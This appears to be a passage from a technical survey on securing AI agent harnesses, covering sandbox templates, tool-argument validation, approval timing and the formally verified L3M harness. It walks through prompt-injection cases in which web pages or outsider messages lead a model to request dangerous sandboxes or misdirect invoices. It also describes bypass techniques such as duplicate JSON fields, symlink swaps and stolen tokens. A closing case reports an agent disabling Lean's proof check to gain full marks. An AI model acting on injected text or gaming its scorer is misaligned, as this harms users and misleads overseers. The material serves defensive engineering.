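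The lookup fixes one version of the template. Otherwise, if an administrator saved a change while the server was creating a sandbox, the sandbox could get the old image and the new mounts, a combination nobody had reviewed. Google Cloud's *Manage sandbox templates* tells customers to delete a template and create a new one to change it. CoreWeave lets administrators edit a template and numbers each revision. Either approach can work if a published version never changes and specifies its image by digest instead of by tag.

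The independent check examines the finished settings because, as with privileged mode, the danger may come from a combination. CoreWeave merges the operator's defaults with the request and then checks the result, so the defaults have to pass the same rules as the caller's values. It rejects settings that break a rule and never silently corrects them, because a silent correction would give the caller a different sandbox from the one requested and could hide from the operator that someone was testing the limits. In Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes API server, which receives all ordinary requests to change the cluster, checks each sandbox as it is created, including those that come from templates. It checks helper containers that run at startup as well as the main container, because a single privileged helper would be enough to reach the host.

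This check needs its own rules, stored separately from the templates. If it read its list of permitted mounts from the template store, one bad edit there would change both the sandbox and the rule for judging it.

The service then records the complete settings, because an investigator months later could not work out from the template's name alone what a sandbox could reach. Finally, it returns a handle, a random string that the service looks up in its own table. The handle contains no container name or network address that would help the caller contact the container engine directly. The service also checks that the caller owns the handle at every use, so someone who finds another customer's handle in a log file cannot use it.

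### Eighteen configurations

Suppose the retailer's application forwards fields from the model's output, and a web page has persuaded the model to request this sandbox:

```
{ "image": "registry.example/tools:latest",
  "service_account": "finance-reports",
  "mount": "/" }
```

The service refuses it as soon as it has parsed the body, because requests have no such fields. It does not have to find out whether the image is safe or what the account can read. A valid request looks like this:

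```
{ "template": "spreadsheet", "size": "small", "minutes": 10 }
```

The operator might offer three templates:

| Template | Runtime | Image | Account | Mounts | Outbound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spreadsheet | gVisor | Python with data libraries, by digest | None | Empty workspace | None |
| documents | gVisor | File converters, by digest | None | Empty workspace | None |
| code-tests | Kata | Compilers and test tools, by digest | None | Empty workspace | The company's package store |

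After the sandbox starts, the application copies the analyst's file into the workspace. If each template comes in three sizes and with two time limits, 10 and 60 minutes, the number of possible configurations is

3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

A reviewer can start all eighteen and test what code in each can reach. Size and time limit should not affect isolation, so the reviewer mostly needs to study three definitions.

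Compare a service that lets callers choose among 50 images, 20 accounts and 100 mounts, and switch privileged mode, host networking and the seccomp filter on or off. It has

50 × 20 × 100 × 2³ = 800,000

configurations, and real image names and paths are free text, so even this figure is far too low. Nobody can review them all, and the operator has to hope that general rules catch the bad combinations.

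With the closed menu, injected text can at most select another of the eighteen configurations at this step, or another of six if the application may use only the spreadsheet template. It could waste money by choosing the largest size and the longest time. The limit of eighteen covers only how the service builds the sandbox, since each configuration can run any script on the analyst's data. Adding one environment variable with a free-text value would make the number of configurations practically unlimited again.

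### Template text is code

The procedure builds a *typed object*, a data structure whose fields the programmer has declared in advance. Many programs instead keep the settings as a text file with gaps, paste values into the gaps, and parse the result. Agent-Sandbox, an open-source project distinct from Kubernetes' Agent Sandbox despite the name, works this way. Simplified, Agent-Sandbox's *Sandbox Template* has lines of this form, with capitals marking the gaps:

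```
image: IMAGE
command: [COMMAND]
value: "ENVIRONMENT VALUE"
```

The file is in YAML, which uses line breaks, indentation and punctuation to separate settings. The template quotes environment values and escapes special characters in them, so the parser reads each value as a single piece of text. But the template inserts the image and the command without quotation marks. If an image value containing a line break reached the template, the text after the break would start a new line of the file, and the parser could treat that line as one of the template's own settings. A comma inside a command item would split it into two items.

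The template alone does not prove that Agent-Sandbox is exploitable, because code that runs earlier may reject such values. But the design makes safety depend on that earlier code catching every character with a special meaning in YAML. With a typed object, the service sets the image field directly and uses a standard library to write the file if it needs one. A line break in the value then stays part of the image name, which matches no image.

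A typed object protects only the structure of the settings, so its image field can still name a hostile image. Templates don't limit callers either if requests can override them. According to Agent-Sandbox's *Templates*, values in the request take priority over values in the template, and a caller who names no template can supply an image directly. The project also has "dynamic" templates, which take the image's name and version from the requested template name. With one of them, requesting `faas-code-python.3.11` selects version 3.11 of an image called `python`, and a caller can replace `python` and `3.11` with almost any other text.

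Agent-Sandbox added this feature to work with software written for E2B, a commercial sandbox service whose interface does not let callers name an image. The feature lets callers choose the image themselves. A team running its own trusted code may well want that convenience, but with it the team can no longer list the configurations that its service might start.

Accepting the template text itself from a caller would be even more dangerous. Template languages such as Go's built-in one, which Agent-Sandbox uses, have conditions, loops and functions, so a template is a small program that the server runs. Its author controls the whole output and can read any data the server passes in, which in Agent-Sandbox includes a field for the user's API key or identifier. In more powerful template languages, the author may also be able to access files or run commands on the server before any sandbox exists.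 Requests that include their own chat template, a program that formats a model's prompt, raise the same problem.

Scanning template text for dangerous words amounts to writing a denylist for a programming language. It is much easier to accept only a template's name and store its text where callers cannot change it. The way operators change templates also needs protection. Agent-Sandbox accepts new template text through its web interface, and anyone who can use that function controls the settings of every later sandbox, so it needs stricter permissions than starting a sandbox. CoreWeave reserves template edits for administrators.

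### Why the client cannot do the checking

A client library may offer only the three approved templates, and a system prompt may tell the model never to request a mount. Both help honest callers and models that follow instructions avoid mistakes, and the library can report an error without waiting for the server. But anyone with valid credentials can send the service a request without using the library or the model. The sender might be a curious customer, a thief with a leaked key, or a sandboxed script that has found a token. Old copies of the library also remain in use after the operator changes a rule.

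A server can leave dangerous fields out of its interface. In LangChain's *create a sandboxtemplate*, users can set the image, resource limits, mounts and an optional proxy, and the service uses its own defaults for everything else. Users can't request privileged mode, even if they write the request by hand instead of using the library, because the interface has no field for it. The server still needs to check the image and mounts that users choose.

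Callers who can contact the container engine directly can skip the resolution procedure, just as they can skip a client library. Podala Narasimha therefore blocks the agent's network route to the Kubernetes API server and also puts rules in that server, which still apply if an agent gets around the gateway and calls the server with a stolen token. His example rule covers only accounts in one namespace, so it would not stop an agent using a token stolen from another. He reports no measurements and argues for the design from how Kubernetes works.

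The Kubernetes documentation describes some ways to bypass the API server's checks. A user with access to a node's control interface can run commands in the pods on that node, and those commands bypass the API server's admission rules and aren't recorded in its audit log. A user who can change a namespace's labels may be able to switch the namespace to a weaker policy. An operator who relies on the API server's checks must not give either permission to the harness or to any account that a sandbox might obtain.

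### How much choice callers need

Developers and researchers often need new packages and unusual hardware, and a fixed set of options can get in their way. If the operator takes a week to add a library, some people will run their code on a less protected machine. But much of what they want to change is inside the sandbox, where they can copy in any files and run any program without changing the settings that protect the host.

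The operator can meet most other needs by adding templates for the callers who have them, which is usually better than adding an option for everyone. In the example, a fourth template adds six configurations, for a total of 24. A new yes-or-no parameter on the original three templates doubles the total from 18 to 36, including some combinations that nobody wanted.

An operator can also limit a parameter without restricting it to a short list of values. Under CoreWeave's policies, a sandbox can declare any range of network addresses, but the service accepts the range only if it fits inside one that the operator allows, and the policy never widens what the caller asked for.

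CoreWeave generally gives callers more choice. A caller can override everything in a template's specification except the attachments that an administrator has added, and the policy then checks the finished settings. A caller's specification cannot include settings that reach the host, such as host networking. This is a good compromise for a company's own engineers, who can still vary the image and resources. But it depends on a thorough policy, and CoreWeave accepts an empty one, which leaves only the platform's built-in limits. Where requests may contain model output, a fixed list of options is safer because the operator does not have to foresee every bad combination.

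### Tools that run on the user's own machine

A coding agent on a laptop has no server, and the user is also the operator. The user may choose weak settings for their own computer, but the model should not be able to make that choice.

A launcher can do the equivalent of server-side resolution by reading the settings before the model reads anything and fixing them for the session. Like the harness's policy, the settings file must be inaccessible to the model, and any change should require a restart or the user's own approval. Settings that come with a downloaded project should be treated only as suggestions.

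On Linux, the kernel can enforce these settings. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) translates the fixed part of a policy into kernel rules and uses a small supervisor for decisions that depend on what the program does as it runs. It needs neither root access nor a container image, and it added about 5 milliseconds to startup on Wang and Zheng's workstation. Speed and inconvenience are therefore weak reasons to go without a sandbox, although this kind of sandbox shares the host's kernel and its flaws. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a micro-VM sandbox for Macs, reports that most people who use coding agents seem to run them without a sandbox, but it describes its evidence for this as anecdotal.

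On company laptops, an administrator can take over the operator's role. Docker's *Policies* describes a proxy that runs on the host, outside the sandbox, and applies the network rules to every outbound web request. An organisation's rules take precedence over the developer's, and the organisation can also control which host folders developers may mount and which MCP servers they may use. A developer could avoid these rules by signing in with a personal account, so Docker lets a company restrict sandboxes on its managed machines to members of the organisation. Without that restriction, the central rules would apply only to people who chose to use them, which is also the weakness of a client library.

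### When the template itself is wrong

A disadvantage of central control is that one mistake in a template affects everyone who uses it. If the operator mounts the wrong folder in the spreadsheet template, every analyst's sandbox exposes that folder, whereas one caller's bad request would have exposed it only once. But the operator can find and correct the mistake in a single template. If hundreds of callers write their own settings, many may make the same mistake, and each one has to be fixed separately.

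Versions limit the damage because the operator can offer a new version to a few callers first and return to the old one if something goes wrong. But publishing a corrected version may not fix sandboxes that are already running. CoreWeave stores each sandbox's complete settings when it starts, and later edits to the template don't change them. CoreWeave lets a sandbox run for up to 30 days, so a faulty one could keep running for a month after the correction unless the operator stopped it. In the example with eighteen configurations, the time limits would end the last faulty sandbox within an hour. Short time limits therefore improve security as well as saving money.

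Administrators can also undo each other's fixes. When an administrator saves a policy, CoreWeave checks a revision marker and rejects the edit if a colleague has changed the policy since that marker was fetched. This prevents overwrites only if the administrator then reads the new policy and reapplies their change to it. If they instead fetch a new marker and resend their old document, the edit passes the check and erases the colleague's work.

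The independent check catches some of what gets through, depending on how general its rules are. A rule against mounting host folders would stop a template that mounted one by mistake. But storage volumes are an ordinary kind of mount, so the check would miss a template that mounted another customer's volume unless it also verified which customer owned the volume.

At CoreWeave, the same administrator role can change both the templates and the policy that governs them. The policy can therefore catch a mistake in a template, but it offers little protection if someone steals an administrator's account, because the thief can edit the policy first. An operator with many customers on shared machines should put different people in charge of the templates and the policy.

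## How tool-argument validation limits what a model can cause

Many tools, such as those that send email or issue refunds, run outside the sandbox. The effects a model can cause through them depend on which arguments the checks allow.

Suppose the retailer's accounts staff have an assistant with this tool:

```
send_invoice(customer_id, amount, email)

customer_id   "C-" followed by four digits
amount        a whole number of cents, from 1 to 500000
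email         an email address of at most 254 characters
```

This description of the arguments is the tool's *schema*. A clerk asks the assistant to bill customer C-1042 for $480 and send the invoice to the customer's accounts department. The model searches recent messages for the address and finds one from an outsider, who claims that the department has moved to a new address. It then makes this call:

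```
{ "customer_id": "C-1042", "amount": 48000,
  "email": "accounts@customer-billing.example" }
```

The call fits the schema. The customer exists, the clerk is allowed to bill that customer, and the amount is what she asked for. But the invoice would go to the outsider, who would learn what the customer bought and could send the customer a copy with different bank details.

Common frameworks would run this call unless the developer had added a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three let developers choose which tools a model can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised.

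### The checks in order

| Check | What it stops in send_invoice |
|---|---|
| Parse strictly and reject unknown fields | A fourth field, `cc`, that copies the invoice to someone else |
| Check types, lengths and ranges | A bill for a negative amount |
| Convert values to one canonical form | A customer number written with a look-alike letter |
| Check that this user may act on this object | A bill to a customer whom another branch handles |
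| Compare authority fields with the request | The outsider's address |
| Run without a shell | Text in an argument that would run as a command |
| Check again where the file or connection opens | An invoice file that someone has swapped for a link to payroll |

The order of the checks matters because later checks rely on earlier ones. For example, a range check only works on a number, and comparing two addresses requires both to be in the same form.

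Arguments arrive as text in JSON, a common data format that doesn't specify what a program should do when a field appears twice. If the checker keeps the first `email` and the tool keeps the last, the checker can approve the customer's address while the tool sends to the outsider's. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) compared 55 pairs of parsers and found that 43 disagreed over repeated or disguised field names. No model in their tests wrote such a field into the call itself, so the attack mostly requires someone who can alter the call in transit. But models did copy such fields into arguments that themselves contained JSON text, so the harness should parse that text as strictly as the call itself.

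Their fix is to parse each call once and give the checker and the tool the same object. If the two run on different machines, the checker rewrites the approved call in a standard form, adds a cryptographic seal, and sends that instead of the original text.

Undeclared fields are a more ordinary danger. JSON Schema, the usual language for describing arguments, permits them unless the schema's author forbids them, and all 5,778 tool schemas that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected from public MCP servers permitted them. Their design drops the extra fields. This protects the tool as well as refusing the call would, but a refusal also alerts the operator, as it does with sandbox requests.

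Checks on types and ranges are routine. *Gecko* (2026), a simulator for testing tool calls, checks for missing fields, wrong types, numbers out of bounds, and text of the wrong length or pattern. But a small mistake can defeat a range check. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's gate let through NaN, the computer value for an undefined number, because the test "greater than the ceiling" is false for NaN. The repaired gate accepts an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the ceiling. In send_invoice, an earlier check rejects NaN because the amount must be a whole number.

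*Canonicalisation* means converting a value to one standard form, which is necessary because the same object can have several names. The path `invoices/../payroll/may.pdf` leads to the payroll folder although it begins with `invoices`, and a web address can identify a machine by name or by number. The harness checks the converted value, so the tool must use that value too. Path rules should compare whole folder names, because a test for text beginning with `/data/invoices` also accepts `/data/invoices-private`. Conversion can also go too far. Removing the dots from email addresses, for example, would merge different people's addresses at many providers. For customer numbers, the simplest rule is to refuse any value that is not already in standard form.

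The harness then checks whether the clerk may bill C-1042. The tool's account can bill every customer, so checking only that account's permissions would repeat the error in Hardy's compiler. As with sandbox requests, the clerk's identity must come from her login, not from an argument. Similarly, the platform in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) attaches the agent's identity to each call separately from the arguments the agent controls.

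The outsider's address fails the next check. All three of send_invoice's arguments (customer, amount and address) are *authority fields*, meaning arguments that decide whom or what an action affects. The customer and amount match the clerk's request, but the address appears in neither her request nor the customer's record, so the harness rejects the call.

Designs differ on how strict this comparison should be. In *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), code treats every argument of a tool that changes something as an authority field, unless the schema marks it as free text, a date or a fixed choice. An authority field's value must exactly match one that the user stated or confirmed. Under this rule, the clerk would have to confirm even the correct address, because she never typed it.

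*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also checks where a value came from. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. The monitor accepts the account in that bill and refuses an account from any other source, even if the tool and amount are the same. This check would let the clerk's assistant take the address from the customer's record without asking her. ToolFence uses a language model to turn the user's request into rules. That model reads no untrusted content, so the outsider's message cannot reach it, but the model can still misread the request. CapLite avoids this risk by deriving its rules with fixed code.

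Matching authority fields does not control free text. An email to the correct recipient can still contain false bank details in its body, and CapLite does not constrain such text. send_invoice avoids this problem because it has no free-text field.

Once the call passes, the tool may need another program to produce the PDF. It should start that program directly and pass each argument as a separate item. If it builds a shell command instead, punctuation in an argument can begin a new command. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) report in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* that three attack commands got past their harness's rules but did nothing, because the programs received the shell symbols as ordinary text. Even without a shell, a program can mistake a value that begins with a hyphen for an option, which has caused some published vulnerabilities. The customer number's fixed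 format prevents that here.

### Between the check and the use

A path that passes every check can point to a different file by the time the tool opens it. Suppose send_invoice attaches a PDF that a script in the sandbox has written to a shared folder. The harness confirms that the path lies in that folder. The script then replaces the PDF with a *symbolic link*, an entry that redirects to another file, and the tool follows the link and attaches a payroll report. Canonicalising the path during the check does not prevent this, because the script can create the link afterwards.

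The tool should therefore open the file without following links, then check and read that same open file. Hegelich and colleagues use the Linux flag `O_NOFOLLOW` when they unpack archives. The flag refuses a link only in the last part of a path, so the folders leading to the file need protection too.

Host names have the same weakness. If the tool fetches the customer's logo from a web address, the harness looks up the host name to check it, and the tool looks it up again to connect. Whoever controls the domain can return a public address for the first lookup and an address inside the retailer's network for the second. Hegelich and colleagues look up the name once, check every address returned, and connect only to those addresses. If the website redirects the tool to another address, the tool has to repeat the check.

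An approval can also fail because it has gone out of date or because it never covered the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, and the approval had never covered what the product ran. Better timing would not have fixed those twelve, because the error was in matching the approval to the action.

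Santos-Grueiro combines the final check and the effect in one indivisible operation. For send_invoice, this could be the database transaction that adds the email to the outgoing queue, so that nobody can withdraw an approval between the check and the queueing.

This final check must find a single approval that is both in force and for the current version. Suppose a manager approves version 7 of an invoice, then approves version 8, then withdraws the approval of version 8. If the service checks separately that some approval is in force and that some approval is for the current version, both checks pass even though the only approval in force is for version 7.

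An agent can read an address in one call and use it twenty calls later, which creates a much longer gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes replacing the two tools involved with one that does both jobs. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), this and two other measures together cut the share of runs with flaws caused by such gaps from 12% to 8%. Combining the tools shortens the gap, but the new tool still needs a check at the point of use.

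### Well-formed arguments and permitted arguments

Several model providers offer *constrained generation*, which makes a model's output fit a schema. As the model writes each piece of a call, the provider rules out continuations that would break the schema. *Validation* happens afterwards, when code checks the finished call and rejects it if it breaks a rule.

Constrained generation would not have stopped the outsider's address, which is a correctly formatted email address. The technique also covers only what the provider's model generates. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out that it cannot protect against a gateway that later rewrites the call or a malicious tool server that writes the schema. It is still worth using because it prevents failed calls. In their tests, OpenAI's version always produced complete arguments.

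But a call can be complete even when the model lacks the information it needs. If `email` is required and the model has found no address, constrained generation prevents it from leaving the field out, so the model may invent one. Models tend to fill required fields even without this constraint. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz added a required field to a familiar file-reading tool without saying what it should contain, three models filled it in 24 of 25 trials. A harness should therefore let the model ask the clerk for an address instead of calling the tool.

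### A bound on the effects

How much can a model cause through send_invoice if it makes the worst possible calls? Let S be the set of states that the session can reach, where a state includes the customer records, the files, the approvals and the calls already made. Let V(s) be the set of arguments that the validator accepts in state s, and F(a, s) the effects of running the tool with arguments a in that state. The model can cause at most

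C = ⋃ F(a, s), taken over every s in S and every a in V(s).

The set C of effects a model can cause through a tool includes the effects of every argument the validator accepts, in every state the session can reach. C depends on what the validator's code actually accepts, which may be more than the operator intended. Like E(H), the set used earlier to decide which components need trust, C does not depend on how likely the model is to misbehave.

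Each check makes V(s) smaller. The schema alone allows 10,000 customer numbers and 500,000 amounts, or

10,000 × 500,000 = 5 billion

combinations, each with any email address in the world. If the clerk handles 40 customers and each has one address on record, the checks on her rights and on the address leave

40 × 500,000 = 20 million.

If the customer and amount must also match her request, one call remains.

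In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluate their policy engine by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent and asking whether the policy would allow any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. This is a harder test than measuring how often a particular attack succeeds against a particular model, and its result stays valid if the operator changes the model but keeps the policy. The test does not cover leaks through the timing or order of permitted calls, which a hijacked agent could still cause.

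### Permitted calls that do harm together

The bound covers every reachable state because earlier calls can change what the validator accepts. Suppose the assistant also has a tool for editing customer records. The outsider's message leads the model to save the new address in the record and then send the invoice. The address now matches the record, so the send_invoice call passes every check. Each call may be permissible by itself, since clerks update addresses and send invoices.

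A model can cause harm by repeating calls that each pass validation. It could send the same correct invoice 300 times, or get around a $5,000 limit by sending ten bills for $4,900 each. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most runtime guards judge each action separately, so they can't enforce rules that depend on how the system's state changes. Hegelich and colleagues tested an idealised policy that judges each action separately on cases they wrote themselves. It missed 4 of 12 multi-step attacks, although two of those four depended on the contents of a single file.

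The validator therefore needs to remember earlier calls. ToolFence gives each task a budget and refuses a second copy of a payment it has already made. Sapien goes further and describes the permitted sequence in a small language. Leaving aside other reads, a policy for the clerk's request might look like this:

```
read_customer(customer_id="C-1042")@c .
send_invoice(customer_id="C-1042", amount=48000,
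             email=PREDICATE(is_address_in_c))
```

The dot means "then", and `@c` saves the lookup result for a later rule to use. The policy permits one lookup, followed by one invoice to the address that the lookup returned. It does not permit a second invoice or any change to the customer's record.

However, a Sapien policy covers only one task. If a message persuaded the model last week to change the address, the record already contains the outsider's address when the clerk makes today's request. Mellafe Zuvic argues that the values used to judge calls must never come from model output, even indirectly. At the retailer, a person must therefore confirm any new billing address in a way the model cannot influence, such as by phoning the customer on a number already on file.

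### Tools that accept programs

These checks work because send_invoice accepts a few simple values. Shell and Python tools instead accept programs as arguments, and no procedure can determine what every possible program will do from its text. A rule that searches for dangerous words, for example, will miss a program that assembles those words as it runs.

Allowing only certain commands gives limited protection, because many ordinary programs can start others. Hegelich and colleagues cite `find`, `tar` and `git`, which all have options that run another program. They block those options individually, but such a denylist would not cover the project code that `pytest` loads. A tool that accepts database queries can pose a similar problem if the query language can change data or call other functions.

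For a shell tool, V(s) includes programs that attempt everything the sandbox permits, so C is almost as large as the set of effects the sandbox allows. The sandbox's mounts, network rules and credentials therefore set the real limit. Argument checks can still catch accidents, such as a command that would delete the wrong folder, but operators should not depend on them to stop an attack.

Like the monitor in *Kairos*, controls closer to the operating system can follow what a program does after it starts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a check's position determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. *ActPlane* (2026) puts its checks in the kernel, where they can detect effects that the agent causes through another program. But like any small core, these controls may not have access to what the clerk asked for.

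### When a check refuses useful work

Strict checks can block legitimate work. The customer's accounts department may really have moved, in which case the clerk still needs to send her invoice. If the assistant keeps refusing, she may copy the invoice into an ordinary email, where no check applies.

A narrower tool often removes the conflict. The retailer could replace send_invoice with a version that takes only a customer and an amount and looks up the address. The model then can't supply a wrong address, and the clerk has nothing extra to confirm. This also removes the delay between reading the address and using it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends distinguishing drafts from sent emails, internal recipients from external ones, and read-only database access from access to sensitive columns. The retailer could let the model draft invoices freely, applying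 the strict rules only when the model sends them.

Some tasks need an exception. Li and colleagues describe a website that emails the user a login code and tells the agent to enter it on another page, so the agent has to follow outside instructions. When a step like this falls outside its rules, ToolFence asks a separate model to review it and can then extend the permissions. That model is part of the trusted base, like any reviewer that can approve calls, so a person should decide on payments and invoices.

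Requests for approval should be rare, because frequent requests make people less careful and, as Li and colleagues point out, users accept most of them. They should also show the details that matter to the decision. For the clerk, that means showing the new address, taken from the same parsed object that the tool will use, beside the one on record.

Clear error messages let the model correct many mistakes without involving a person. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a refusal names the rule the call broke and suggests a permitted next step. The paper also replayed correct solutions through its fixed rules, which refused none of the 27 authorised calls they checked. Those rules came from a written policy for a known set of tasks, so this is weak evidence about more open-ended work. The rules also could not account for anything said only in conversation.

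An attacker may learn from error messages too. Mellafe Zuvic gave an attacking model the reason for each refusal over 40 rounds, and none of its 29 unauthorised attempts succeeded. The test was small, but knowing about an exact-match rule does not make it easier for an attacker to satisfy. Error messages should still leave out private data. For the outsider's address, the message could state that the address does not match the customer's record and suggest asking the clerk, without revealing the address on file.

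## What has been proved about harness code

These checks can fail if their own code is wrong. A path check can pass tests on a thousand malicious paths and still let another through, whereas a proof can cover every possible path. Few teams have proved anything about harness code. The most ambitious attempt is L3M, a harness that a team at Amazon wrote in Lean and described in a paper also called *L3M*.

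Lean is a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs about them. A small program called the kernel, unrelated to an operating system kernel, checks every step of a proof, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. If a developer changes L3M in a way that breaks one of its theorems, the harness no longer builds.

### What L3M trusts

L3M trusts the person who writes the first *grant*, a record of what an agent may do, and who answers the harness's questions. It also trusts the following code:

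- Lean's kernel and compiler
- six small C files that make system calls
- the Linux kernel
- four programs that the harness runs (git, tmux, unshare and timeout)
- a fixed set of certificates for verifying websites
- the model provider's API

The ledger of grants and the settings are trusted too. The model, its tool results, all repositories and all plugins are untrusted.

The compiler and the C files are on the list because a proof about a program does not cover the machine code that runs. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean's users rely on, explains that checking a proof requires only the kernel. Running the program also requires a compiler that preserves its meaning, and any C code that replaces a Lean function must behave the same way. A bug in one of L3M's six C files could therefore make L3M open the wrong file even though every theorem about paths is true.

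### From a grant to a web request

Suppose the retailer's analyst wants her assistant to read published retail statistics, and the person in charge grants it network access to one host, `stats.example`. The harness stores the grant where the agent cannot write. When the agent starts, the harness creates a *token* for each kind of access in the grant. The network token lists the permitted hosts, in this case only `stats.example`.

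A token is a value that only one module of the program can create, and every function that reaches the network requires a network token as an argument. The build fails if a developer writes a tool that calls the operating system directly or makes its own token. The harness offers the model only the tools that the agent's tokens cover. This agent has no token for pushing code to a repository, so the harness does not offer the push tool.

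The model now calls the tool to fetch a page. The tool compares the address with the hosts in its token before it makes any request, and the code that opens the connection compares them again. If the model follows an instruction in an earlier page to post the sales figures to `collector.example`, the request fails. The model could still put some of those figures into an address at `stats.example`, because the token doesn't limit what a request contains.

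Agents can also write new tools as Lean programs, which receive only the tokens the agent already holds. For example, an agent that keeps searching the same folders can turn the search into a tool without gaining access to anything new. The harness rejects unsafe constructions before it loads a program, but the theorem about this check covers only the functions and constants named directly in the program.

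### The main theorems

The theorem on paths rules out file-tool paths that lead outside the agent's own folders, such as `../payroll/may.pdf`. It depends only on Lean's kernel, but it covers only the text of the path, not symbolic links. The code that opens files does not follow symbolic links, but that protection depends on the file system and the C code behaving as expected.

Another theorem concerns agents that start other agents. L3M refuses a request for a child whose grant would exceed its parent's, and the theorem states that

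g_child ≤ g_parent

when the child starts. It is harder to extend this to a whole family of agents. The obvious claim, that every descendant stays within the first agent's stored grant, is false, and the developers proved that with a counterexample. A child also gets access to its parent's own branches of the code, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. The theorem they could prove allows for these additions.

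Even with this result, a grandchild can have more access than its parent. If the first agent may reach two hosts and gives its child only one, it can later give the grandchild both, because L3M compares a new grant with the grant of whoever issues it. The theorem stops applying once a person issues a new grant partway down the tree.

L3M treats budgets similarly. A parent that may make 100 model calls can lend 30 to one child and 40 to another, leaving itself at most 30. The proof covers one batch of loans, and extending it to all the loans and repayments in a session would require a further argument.

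L3M also has a theorem that the harness creates a token only for access that the grant confers. Lean's kernel checks the theorem's proof, but the rule that nobody can forge a token depends on a separate program that inspects the code during each build and has not been proved correct.

The last of these theorems states that, under the default settings, L3M always reviews a call to a tool if the tool's effects cannot be undone and no token limits their reach. Pushing code to a remote repository cannot be undone, but it needs no review because the agent's token already lists the permitted repositories. Shell commands meet both conditions, so L3M reviews every one.

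"Review" here usually means that another model, by default a smaller one, reads the call and the agent's reason for it, and may suggest a safer tool. If the reviewer judges the call safe and the agent still chooses it, the call runs. A person decides only if the two models still disagree after another round, and in an unattended session a setting determines the outcome instead. Text that fools both models can therefore get an irreversible call through without anyone seeing it, and the theorem would still be true. The developers accept this, and describe review as an extra defence behind the tokens.

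### What L3M leaves unproved

L3M has theorems about individual checks, but none that a whole session is safe. Its developers argue that the checks work together but have not proved it. They also have not proved that a malicious Lean program cannot affect the host while the harness loads it. A grant can also include an unsandboxed shell, which the confinement argument does not cover, and review is then the only safeguard between the model and the host.

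Even where the theorems apply, a hijacked model can do anything its grant allows. It can write a bad patch or delete useful work, although L3M can restore files changed through its own file tools. A hijacked model that may read a secret key and push to a repository can publish the key. A hijacked model can also write misleading text to the user, who may paste it somewhere the harness does not control. Cloud credentials need separate care because the tool that requests them receives their actual values.

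The developers exclude denial of service, leaks through timing and similar side channels, and changes made by programs outside L3M. They also exclude reads through a *hard link*, a second name for the same file, if the link already gave access to a file outside the agent's folders. L3M removes text that looks like a password from tool output and marks the output as untrusted, but the developers do not claim that either step provides security. Unless someone sets a limit on model calls, L3M does not limit how much the provider can bill for them.

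Most of this long list would apply to any harness. L3M is unusual in stating its assumptions precisely enough for someone to check them. For example, the theorem about restoring files explicitly assumes that Git returns the same bytes it stored.

### The cost in completed work

The developers measured how much these restrictions reduced performance on Terminal-Bench 4.0.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out in a container. They chose 37 tasks that worked in their environment and that Claude Code had finished in a median time of an hour or less. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5, with three attempts per task and 75 minutes per attempt. Claude Code ran with its permission checks off, and its shell had network access, which L3M's sandboxed shell lacks.

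| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | Model calls per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 |
| L3M with shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 |
| L3M with shell, review, disagreements approved | 40.5% | 100.9 |
| L3M with shell, review, disagreements refused | 43.2% | 107.3 |
| L3M without shell | 27.0% | 53.3 |
| L3M without shell or agent-written tools | 24.3% | 41.5 |

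Without a shell, every available action was either reversible or limited by a token. Agents solved 27.0% of tasks this way, compared with 41.7% with a shell, so *L3M* concludes that about two thirds of what the shell achieves is possible without it. Successful attempts fell by a larger proportion, from 34 to 18, so agents without a shell were also less reliable. Letting agents write their own tools gained one task out of 37. The row for agents with a shell may be missing a task, because 41.7% matches 15 tasks out of 36 but no whole number out of 37.

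Review made no clear difference to the number of tasks solved, but each reviewed call added about 2.6 model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds. The reviewer eventually judged about 90% of the shell commands safe. The agent switched to a safer tool in about 6% of cases and withdrew the command in another 2%. A further 2.4% ended in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle. At that rate, a person could probably give each disagreement proper attention. But the runs included no attacks, so they didn't test whether the reviewer would catch a harmful command.

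The developers had not tuned L3M's prompts or tools, and its shell had different access from Claude Code's, so the gap between the two systems does not measure how much proofs reduce performance. Comparing L3M's own configurations is fairer, and suggests that the performance loss comes mainly from removing the shell, which an operator could also do in a harness without proofs.

### Proofs about models of a harness

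L3M's theorems concern functions that the harness runs. Some other projects prove results about a simplified model, and these apply to the real system only if it matches the model. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, proves both kinds of result, but its proofs do not cover tools' descriptions of themselves or their hidden effects. For *PerMIT*, the design for protecting agents' memory, Lean has checked a single-user version but not the protocol for sharing memory between users. The paper notes that this check does not establish that a deployed harness matches the model.

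*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to protect the scores of agent evaluations. An agent can sometimes raise its score without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In one case, an agent asked to prove a theorem in Lean submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that turned off Lean's kernel check. The scoring program ran in a separate environment and rebuilt the project from scratch, but it applied the setting and gave full marks. The mistake was to let the agent's submission configure the program that scored it, much like letting a caller choose its own sandbox settings.

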